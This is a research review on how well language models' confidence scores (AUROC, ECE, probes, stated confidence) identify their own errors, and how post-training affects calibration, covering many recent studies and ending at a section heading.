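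*Beyond Calibration* found that translating its questions into Marathi, an Indian language, changed the results only modestly. The models ranked their answers less well on 201 new questions about local events in the Marathi press, where AUROC after answering was 0.579 for GPT-5.4 and 0.616 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These questions also differ from the translated ones in other ways, so their local subject matter may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

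### Future events

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench and used it to test five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. All the events resolved after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Each model answered between 64% and 69% of the questions correctly. The paper reports accuracy, ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC.

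Its other figures suggest a weak ranking. Each model's mean confidence in its wrong answers was only 1 to 5 points below its overall mean. The error rates Nel gives for answers above 70%, 80% and 90% confidence imply an AUROC of a little under 0.6 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because the outcomes partly depend on chance. As an earlier section showed, even a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly from 50% to 100% has an AUROC of only 0.72.

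The calibration figures need more caution. Nel reports an ECE of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extended reasoning made calibration worse. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave only one value below 50%. Only 40% of the events happened, so predicting "yes" every time would have made it right about 40% of the time, and it was right about 65% of the time. It was almost certainly stating its confidence in whichever answer it gave. The ECE calculation treated those numbers as probabilities of "yes", so a confident and correct "no" counted as a serious error. GPT-5.2's mean confidence in its answers was 80% and its accuracy was 65%, so it was overconfident by about 15 points rather than the 40 implied by its ECE.

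### The newest public models

Few tests of the newest models report AUROC. *EarthRecord* (2026) reports it for agents that use satellite records to answer 226 questions about changes in land. Each agent gives its confidence with each answer.

| Model | AUROC | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
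| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The models use the confidence scale very differently. GPT-6 Astra gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 45% of its runs and was right in 99% of those, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 89% of its runs and was right in 85% of those. Part of each AUROC comes from giving different confidence to two kinds of question. The first four models were right on 94% to 96% of runs where they could compute the answer from the records and 78% to 87% of runs where they needed a map, and their mean confidence was lower on the map questions.

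GPT-6 Sol had a similar AUROC of 0.782 on the case descriptions in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, with a 95% interval from 0.638 to 0.909. On the exam questions it made fewer than five errors, too few for the study to calculate AUROC.

Other recent tests report calibration or related figures but not AUROC. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models tried to name the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time with a mean confidence of 17.5%, and only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time with a mean confidence of 43%, and 5.1% of its answers were wrong with that much confidence (80% or more). Fable's high-confidence answers are more trustworthy, but these figures don't show how well either model ranks its other answers.

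*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents from six laboratories on question answering and found worse results. Of the wrong answers, 72% had a stated confidence of at least 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had a mean confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. Such scores could still rank answers well if small differences near the top helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but a user would need AUROC or the individual scores to check.

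*ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), reports Brier scores for 15 slightly older models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions are practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) model scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%. Giving every answer a confidence equal to overall accuracy would have scored 0.143 for Gemini and 0.208 for the volunteer. Compared with that baseline, the volunteer's confidences roughly halved the score, while Gemini's reduced it by 28%. One person is a very small sample, but the comparison shows how similar Brier scores can hide a difference in the quality of the confidences when accuracy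 also differs.

Results from tests that let models decline to answer can't be converted into AUROC, because a declined question has no answer to mark right or wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) combines answering, declining and confidence into one score, which ranges from 0.31 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA count wrong answers and declined questions separately. A model that declines often may be declining the questions it would get wrong, or it may just be cautious about everything.

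### Do stronger models rank their answers better?

Values near 0.8 are common for capable models on broad knowledge tests and for reasoning models in mathematics, though many models fall well below that on MMLU. The highest values, above 0.9, mostly come from small trivia or medical tests on which the model made fewer than ten errors. Values between 0.5 and 0.6 occur with very small models, in languages and on local subjects that the models know poorly, and in forecasting.

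Within a family, larger models usually rank their own answers better than much smaller ones. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor on trivia and found that its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks generally rose with model size, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Grimbly found that AUROC was about 0.06 higher for every 10 percentage points of accuracy across 287 combinations of model and language. Much of this improvement could come from the task becoming easier for the model, which raises AUROC even for an ideal judge.

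Among strong models, capability is only loosely related to how well they rank their answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a higher AUROC than Opus 5.5 in *EarthRecord*, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.649 in Cacioli's atlas, below the small open model GPT-oss-20B at 0.793. AUROC is also hard to estimate when a model makes few errors. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for GPT-5 nano on 108 medical questions, but GPT-5's score is based on only six errors, as is GPT-4.1 nano's 0.873. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so it had no AUROC.

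The ranking of models can also change with the form of the question. Twenty of the models in the atlas took another test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. Their AUROC on that test did not correlate with their AUROC for stated confidence on MMLU.

Newer generations give a clearer comparison, because Cacioli asked each one the same questions.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
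| Gemma 3 27B | 79% | 0.565 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94% | 0.771 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 0.708 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 0.792 |

Opus improved from 0.708 in version 4.1 to 0.798 in version 4.5, then stayed level, at 0.806 in version 4.6 and 0.792 in version 4.7. Each model made only roughly 75 to 85 errors, so the differences among the last three versions could easily be due to chance.

A model's AUROC can rise because it gives its errors lower confidence or because it stops making the errors it was most confident in. To separate these two causes, Cacioli looked at questions that Gemma 3 had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. There were 321 such questions, and Gemma 4 answered 83% of them correctly. On the rest, Gemma 4 was barely less confident than Gemma 3. It also averaged 91% confidence on the 32 questions that it got wrong and Gemma 3 had got right. Gemma 4's higher AUROC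 therefore came mainly from answering more questions correctly.

Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of the 80 confident errors that Opus 4.1 made. On the questions it still got wrong, mean confidence fell from 89 to 81, which Cacioli interprets as better monitoring. But confidence fell by almost the same amount, from 86 to 78, on the questions it now got right. Lower confidence on hard questions, whether or not the answers are right, improves the ranking of answers across a whole test, but it is weak evidence that the model can tell which of its answers to those questions are wrong.

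## Why are a model's own errors hard for it to detect?

A model judges its own answer with the same weights that produced it. If those weights link the 2010 Rosenblatt Award to Geoffrey Hinton instead of Michio Sugeno, the link favors "Hinton" both when the model answers and when it is asked whether "Hinton" is correct. Checking the answer helps only if the check uses information that the model missed when answering.

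### The judge and the answerer share their knowledge

An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each question has one right and one wrong option. The right option looks convincing to the model 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, independently. If the model is shown options at random, whether an option looks convincing separates right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.80.

Now the model has to answer. It picks whichever option looks convincing, and guesses if both or neither do. Out of 100 questions, the results are:

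| | Chosen answer looks convincing | Chosen answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 |

The same impression now gives an AUROC of only 0.65, because the model has already used it to discard most of the options that looked wrong and were. Most of the errors that remain are ones that look right to the model.

The model can detect its errors better by considering the option it rejected. Its answer is right 64 times out of 68 when only one option looked convincing, but only 16 times out of 32 when both or neither did. Using this distinction as the confidence score brings AUROC back to 0.80.

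This may be why the model in experiments by Kadavath and colleagues judged short answers considerably better when the prompt listed five of its sampled answers before asking for P(True). The gain was smaller for programs and worked solutions in mathematics. In another test, the researchers replaced the last option of MMLU questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse, which suggests that the models were better at comparing options than at deciding whether any of them was right.

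Kadavath and colleagues found that models had more trouble judging their own samples than samples from smaller models. They suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model is overconfident about them.

However, smaller models' samples were easier for models of every size to judge. The smallest model's own samples should therefore have been the easiest for it to judge, which wouldn't happen if the difficulty came from judging its own work. A simpler explanation is that stronger models make more plausible mistakes. Judging also improved with size, so a stronger model is better at judging, but its own samples are harder to judge.

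### Errors that repeat in every sample

Drawing more samples doesn't reveal an error if the model gives the same wrong answer each time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error. They took the model's answer at temperature 0, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning.

An error can meet this definition even if the model is noticeably unsure. Suppose the model gives a wrong single-token answer a probability of 80% and one other answer the remaining 20%. At temperature 1, all 15 samples will give the wrong answer 3.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, so all 15 samples will give it about 40% of the time. Measuring agreement at a low temperature therefore produces more unanimous errors.

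Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. In their trivia test, Meyer and colleagues found that newer models also repeat some of their errors.

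Tan and colleagues separately compared right answers with each kind of error to see which scores can detect self-consistent errors. The table averages their AUROC figures over both question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Agreement in meaning among ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
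| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for sampling agreement follows almost directly from the definition, because these errors were chosen for their agreement. The drops for P(True) and the probes are more informative, since neither score counts samples, yet both are worse at detecting the errors that the model repeats.

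These figures also suggest that sampling agreement could become less useful as models improve. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so a mixture of the two kinds of error gives a weighted average of the two columns. The AUROC of sampling agreement is about 0.78 if a quarter of a model's errors are self-consistent, and about 0.57 if three-quarters are. A better model could make fewer errors and still have a lower AUROC, because the errors it no longer makes are the ones that agreement could detect.

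A second model often doesn't make the same mistake. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is why the second model's probe helps in the last row of the table. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its activations predicts whether the answer is right.

Part of this gain comes from using a more capable second model. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on its own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Combining it with a probe on Llama3.1-70B raised this to 0.879, while combining it with one on Llama3.2-3B raised it only to 0.845. But the probe on Llama3.2-3B reached 0.813 alone, almost as high as the probe on Qwen2.5-7B, even though Llama3.2-3B is smaller and didn't write the answers. This suggests that Qwen2.5-7B's activations don't hold a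 clear record of its own mistakes.

Tan and colleagues didn't test where self-consistent errors come from. They suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

### Information that doesn't reach the stated confidence

The probes in that table detected errors better than P(True) did, so a model's activations may contain information that its self-assessments leave out. Other studies found an even larger gap for stated confidence. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* tested eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Probes on seven of them had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.88, a range that is often repeated, although the models' stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs of only 0.527 to 0.683 for stated percentages, and even this weak ranking came from the 3% to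 13% of responses that stated less than the maximum confidence.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used separate prompts to ask for an answer, for confidence without an answer, and for both together. They then trained two probes on the models' activations. The first used activations at the end of the answer-only prompt to predict accuracy, the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. The second used activations from the confidence-only prompt to predict the stated confidence.

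On new questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy and 85% of the variation in its stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space along which its prediction rises. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

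To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes, Miao and Ungar computed the average difference between the model's activations when it stated high confidence and when it stated low confidence. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model was running. Llama-3.1-8B's mean stated confidence on TriviaQA was 48% without this intervention and ranged from 18% to 88% with it, depending on the sign and size of the multiple. A developer can therefore use the direction to change the model's stated confidence without retraining it.

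Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state a confidence. The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. The axes on a chart of people's height and weight are perpendicular, but taller people still tend to weigh more. Two probes can likewise read perpendicular directions and make strongly correlated predictions. How much information stated confidence leaves out depends on how well the two scores predict correctness, not on the angle between the directions.

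They also found that asking for an answer and a confidence together changed the angle, an effect they call "reasoning contamination". Using average differences between activations instead of probe weights, they measured a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the model gave only a confidence and as low as −0.63 when it gave both. In *Beyond Calibration*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence ranked mathematics answers much better after the model had solved the problems than before, so the effect may not apply to stronger models or when the answer and confidence come from separate requests.

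Probes also have an advantage over stated confidence because they are trained on graded answers and the model's stated confidence isn't, so some of the gap reflects training. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* provides better evidence that the information exists but doesn't reach the output. In its experiments, replacing activations at the position where the model writes its confidence shifted the stated confidence but left 83% of the answers unchanged. Replacing them in the middle of the question had no effect.

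A model's activations sometimes contain little information about correctness that its stated confidence leaves out. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of a score based on the model's output probabilities. The activations also contained no further information about correctness that helped predict when the model would decline to answer.

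### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe can reach a high AUROC by learning which questions are hard for the model, without detecting any errors. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe reads activations from before the model answers, so it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) drew ten samples per question and compared right and wrong answers only within the same question. A probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance, but less often than it did across all questions. Most of its overall AUROC therefore came from differences between questions. Agreement among the samples ranked answers to the same question about as well as the probe did.

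*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar split in models that run text through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. But they still helped separate two answers to the same question. Difficulty therefore explains much, but not all, of what probes achieve.

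A probe could also learn whether the model judges its answer to be right, instead of whether the answer is right. The two usually agree, so ordinary test questions can't show which one the probe has learned. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) therefore uses cases where they conflict, such as a wrong answer that the model judges to be right. It tests four models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual recall.

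In every model, a direction associated with the model's own judgement in one subject still performed above chance in the other. The direction associated with actual correctness did not transfer, and its estimated performance in the other subject was below chance in every test. A probe may therefore carry over to a new subject because the model's judgement looks similar in both. Such a probe would miss wrong answers that the model judges correct, which are the errors users most need help finding.

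This fits the results for self-consistent errors, where the average AUROC of probes fell from 0.81 to 0.75 when the probes came from the other question set. It also affects how to interpret *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), in which probes detected corrupted reasoning that the model's confidence didn't reflect. The corrupted steps didn't come from the model's own mistaken beliefs, so they could be easier to detect in its activations than an error it made itself.

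### Confidence in answers labelled as the model's own

A chat model's input labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant, which is the model itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether this label affects the model's confidence. The study put the same answer in either an assistant message or a user message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. It used six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and repeated the main test on GPT-5.2.

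The table shows how much higher the figures were on MMLU when the answer was in the assistant's message. For the last column, the models chose one of seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and the researchers converted the phrases to numbers.

| | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, six open models | +16 points | +18 points | +27 points |
| ECE, six open models | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.26 |
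| Mean confidence, GPT-5.2 | +8 points | +11 points | +22 points |
| ECE, GPT-5.2 | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.11 |

The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B. It also appeared in tests without listed options. On the school math problems in GSM8K, the open models' average P(True) was 20 points higher for answers in the assistant's message.

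These results are the opposite of what we would expect from sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly trust their own output, since they wouldn't have produced an answer without some confidence in it. That reasoning applies to answers the model chose, but on MMLU the researchers put all four options in the assistant's message in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen. Presenting an answer as the model's own was therefore enough to raise its confidence.

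Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, because only one is right. The total averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the assistant's message, and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message, so the models were overconfident in both cases. Since three-quarters of these answers were wrong, almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration.

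The wording of the prompts may account for part of the effect on stated percentages, since the question was about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. A better-controlled test would change only the label.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which takes no extra effort and lowers ECE. It's less clear whether it helps find errors. If labeling answers as the assistant's raised confidence in all of them by the same amount, AUROC wouldn't change. Their plots suggest the increase varies, since some wrong answers had a confidence near zero in the user's message and up to 60% in the assistant's. Comparing the AUROC of the two versions would show whether moving the answer to the user's message also makes confidence better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

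### A sense of difficulty shared across models

A model's confidence could also follow a general impression of how hard a question is, one that many models share. Moran and colleagues tested this with 19 models in *LLM Metacognition*, a research post from the company Pareto. They gave the models questions from SQuAD, a reading test, without the passages that contain the answers. Before answering, each model had to say, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly.

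A model's average confidence was almost unrelated to its average accuracy. To compare the models question by question, Moran and colleagues assumed that each yes or no depended on whether a hidden continuous score crossed a threshold. They estimated how strongly these scores were correlated between models. One common factor explained 55% of the variation. A second explained another 30%, but a similar one appeared when they shuffled the questions, so they attribute it to the method. They conclude that the models share one scale of difficulty and that the models differ mainly in how hard a question must be before they answer no.

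They also steered Mistral-7B, which wasn't among the 19 models, along a single direction in its activations. By changing only the steering strength, they could match the yes-or-no answers of each of the 19 about 80% of the time. This is less impressive if most answers are the same, because two models that each say yes to 80% of questions at random will agree 68% of the time.

Models can share a scale and still have self-knowledge. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others, so accurate self-assessments would be correlated too. The important test is whether a model's departures from the shared scale predict its own successes and failures, but Moran and colleagues leave this for later work. Their stronger evidence against self-knowledge is that average confidence isn't linked to average accuracy. If models knew their own abilities, those that could answer more questions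 would say yes more often.

Kadavath and colleagues had run a version of the missing test in 2022. They trained two models of the same size on different data and then trained each to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer. On trivia questions that only one of the two models got right, the averages were:

| | Only model A was right (650 questions) | Only model B was right (826 questions) |
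|---|---|---|
| Model A's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave values about 6 points higher to the questions it could answer itself, which is a small gap compared with the difference between success and failure on these questions.

Ashuach and colleagues found a similarly small advantage for probes on a model's own activations when they tested questions on which two models differed. On factual questions, the advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as it would if it came from the model retrieving facts from memory. In mathematics, it didn't appear consistently at any depth, perhaps because whether a model can solve a problem depends mostly on the problem itself, which another model can process equally well.

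P(IK) can also respond to new information. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the question followed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. An estimate based only on the question's difficulty would have stayed the same, although another model could also notice that the article contains the answer.

### Familiar names

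This impression may come partly from whether the model recognizes the names in a question. When Ashuach and colleagues cut their questions down to names and nouns, probes could still predict much of what they had predicted from the full factual questions.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a mechanism of this kind inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, one group of internal features pushed the model toward saying it couldn't answer. Features that responded to familiar people and things suppressed this default. The model therefore named a sport for Michael Jordan but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model claimed Batkin played chess.

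This mechanism can fail because a model can recognize a person's name without knowing a particular fact about them. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress "I don't know", but the model couldn't recall a correct title. The researchers traced only selected examples in one model, so they could explain how such errors can arise but not how common they are.

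### Confidence in behavior

All these experiments except the tracing of individual examples depend on a confidence score or a trained predictor. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead used methods from research on animals to test whether models act on their confidence. It tested models released from early 2024 to August 2025 on scientific and factual questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

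In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. The model first sees how often the teammate was right on other questions. If the model can use information about its own uncertainty, it should pass the teammate the questions that the model got wrong in an earlier test.

A model could also choose to answer the questions it can get right by noticing which ones look hard. Ackerman adjusted for each question's topic, length and other visible features. Where he had access to token probabilities, he also adjusted for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these adjustments, many models still tended to answer the questions they had got right before. The link was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3, and few models showed it on all four question sets.

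Correctness is a demanding standard, because a model can use its confidence sensibly even if that confidence is often wrong. In the earlier test, the probability that models gave their top answer had an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman also correlated the models' decisions with how spread out their earlier answer probabilities were. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, so some models did act on something related to their own uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* found that a model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty better than chance before fine-tuning.

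The models also often relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Some models, especially OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had been right every time. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever got more right answers than its better player would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

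In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tested whether a model can anticipate its own answer. He told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. In comparison runs, he said the answer had been lost and asked the model to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at most about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, he could rule out random guessing, picking implausible options and adding noise as explanations for this difference on both multiple-choice sets.

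These results could come from models recognizing which questions are hard for language models in general. Ackerman adjusted for features that people might associate with difficulty, but not for whether other models got the same questions right. A question can look easy and still be hard for most language models, and a model could recognize this without information specific to itself. Controlling for other models' results would show how much of the remaining correlation comes from self-knowledge.

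## Does post-training make confidence less well calibrated?

Most studies of answer-token probability have found that post-training makes it less well calibrated, usually by making it too high. Results for sampling agreement and stated confidence are less consistent, and depend on the training method and on whether the model reasons before it answers.

### Early before-and-after comparisons

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A to D on part of MMLU, then grouped the options by probability and plotted the share of correct options in each group. The base model's probabilities generally matched these shares, but they matched much less well after post-training. The plots include options the model didn't choose, so they also test whether options with a probability of 5% are correct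 5% of the time.

Lower accuracy doesn't explain the change. The two versions of GPT-4 scored about the same on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and post-training made the model considerably more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But OpenAI disclosed little about the training beyond its use of RLHF, so we can't tell from the plots which stage harmed calibration.

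A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found that their RLHF model also looked very badly calibrated. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three tests. This result also concerns the probabilities the model assigns to answers, not the confidence it states in words.

Suppose a base model choosing between two options gives its preferred one 70% on one question and 90% on another, and training raises every probability to the power 2.5 before rescaling. The two figures become 89% and 99.6%, and a temperature of 2.5 brings them back to exactly 70% and 90%. The same adjustment repaired the RLHF model's calibration, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened its probabilities in roughly the same way on every question, as lowering the temperature to 0.4 would. This is consistent with earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models had bias scores close to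 those of a base model at a lower temperature.

The same temperature worked on all three tests, so a temperature chosen using graded answers in one subject might also work in another. However, Kadavath and colleagues describe this as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature can repair. For example, if training raised confidence a lot on some questions and barely at all on others, a single temperature could not correct both. The experiment also predates RLVR.

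In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B themselves so that they could study each training stage separately. They measured the ECE of token probabilities on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and choosing an option in MMLU. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they used either Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that a GPT model wrote, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote.

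Fine-tuning generally worsened calibration, and more training usually worsened it further. On MMLU, however, the first pass through the OpenAssistant data improved calibration before later passes worsened it. Alpaca did more harm than an equal amount of OpenAssistant data, and the researchers suspect this is because Alpaca's examples are more alike. When they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, expected calibration error (ECE) rose only slightly as training continued, often by around 0.001.

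Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model they had fine-tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further harm to calibration. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because they used LoRA for the RLHF stage to save computing power, and their own results show that LoRA limits damage to calibration. The starting model was also already poorly calibrated. Their experiment is still good evidence that SFT can harm calibration.

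### Why next-token training favors calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why base models are calibrated and why post-training can change this. The theory defines confidence as sampling agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. The model counts as right if that answer matches the reference.

Suppose a base model's favorite answer has 70% of the samples on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. A simple correction would lower the model's loss on these questions. It multiplies the probability of every wording of the favorite answer by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3, so the favorite falls from 70% to 60% and the rest rises from 30% to 40%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text, so the average change per question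 is

−0.6 ln(6/7) − 0.4 ln(4/3) = 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023

For any confidence c and accuracy a, the same kind of correction reduces the loss by

a ln(a/c) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − c))

This is zero if c equals a and positive otherwise, so every miscalibrated model could reduce its loss in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved the reverse, that if a model is perfectly calibrated, shifting probability between the favorite answer and the rest based only on the confidence cannot reduce the loss.

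That proof shows that a correction exists, but not that training finds it. The researchers assume that during pretraining a model learns any correction it can learn easily. An earlier theorem about slightly larger networks gives this assumption some support, but they haven't proved it for real language models.

The correction must also be easy for a model that writes one token at a time. Suppose a model answers the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award by starting with "Michio" 40% of the time, "Geoffrey" 10% of the time, and "The" 50% of the time, as in "The winner was". If 60% of the answers that start with "The" name Michio Sugeno, the model gives his name 70% of the time in total. To lower that to 60%, the model has to change the probabilities of the three openings to about 34%, 13% and 52%, and also lower Sugeno's share after "The" from 60% to 49%. It can do this only if it can estimate,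 before it writes the first word, which answer each opening will lead to.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that if a model can estimate at every step how likely it is to give each answer, a small additional circuit is enough to make the correction. Making these estimates doesn't require identifying the right answer. The theory needs a stronger result, however, because a circuit that exists may still be hard to learn.

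The theory applies to pretraining and SFT, which both minimize next-token loss. RLHF, DPO and RLVR have other objectives, so the theory neither predicts nor rules out calibration after them. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its work before answering, can break calibration even in a base model, because the model can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before doing the work. The theory also requires questions similar to the training data, so the researchers wouldn't be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA.

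If SFT preserves calibration in theory, overfitting is a likely explanation for the harm that Zhu and colleagues found. The theoretical argument is about loss on new text, but a model trained repeatedly on a small dataset can keep reducing its loss on that dataset while its loss on new text rises. Nakkiran and colleagues explain overconfident image classifiers in the same way, since developers often keep training them to improve accuracy after the test loss has begun to rise.

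### More than 650 tests of sampling agreement

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA, SimpleQA, the school math problems in GSM8K, and a set of mostly competition math problems. For each question, they drew 50 samples at temperature 1, with five examples in the prompt to show the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or with chain-of-thought reasoning. Another language model grouped the answers by meaning where comparing strings wasn't enough. The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations and measured calibration with SmoothECE.

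| | Short answer or sentence | Reasoning first, on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Well calibrated in nearly all tests | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on competition problems |

Size made no clear difference to calibration for base models that answered directly, and even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. High accuracy alone can't explain their good calibration, because SimpleQA is hard and calibration error had no visible relationship to accuracy.

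Reasoning base models were underconfident on GSM8K because their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the samples. If 60% of the samples agree on an answer and such answers are right 98% of the time, the confidence is 38 points too low. Mistakes in individual solutions scatter the other samples among many wrong answers, so the right answer is still usually the most common.

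The researchers compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, while the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. This is what we would expect from the theory, and it contradicts the idea that SFT causes all the miscalibration. However, the comparison covers only one lineage of 7-billion-parameter models, and the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new objective.

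In a more specific test, the researchers checked whether base models are miscalibrated exactly when they can't predict their own answers. They trained small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models, separately for each of the three answer styles, to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter predicted this distribution well, and poorly calibrated where it predicted badly, which was mostly with chain-of-thought reasoning. The adapters never saw the correct answers, so they couldn't have learned calibration from which answers were right.

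### Why rewards can cause overconfidence

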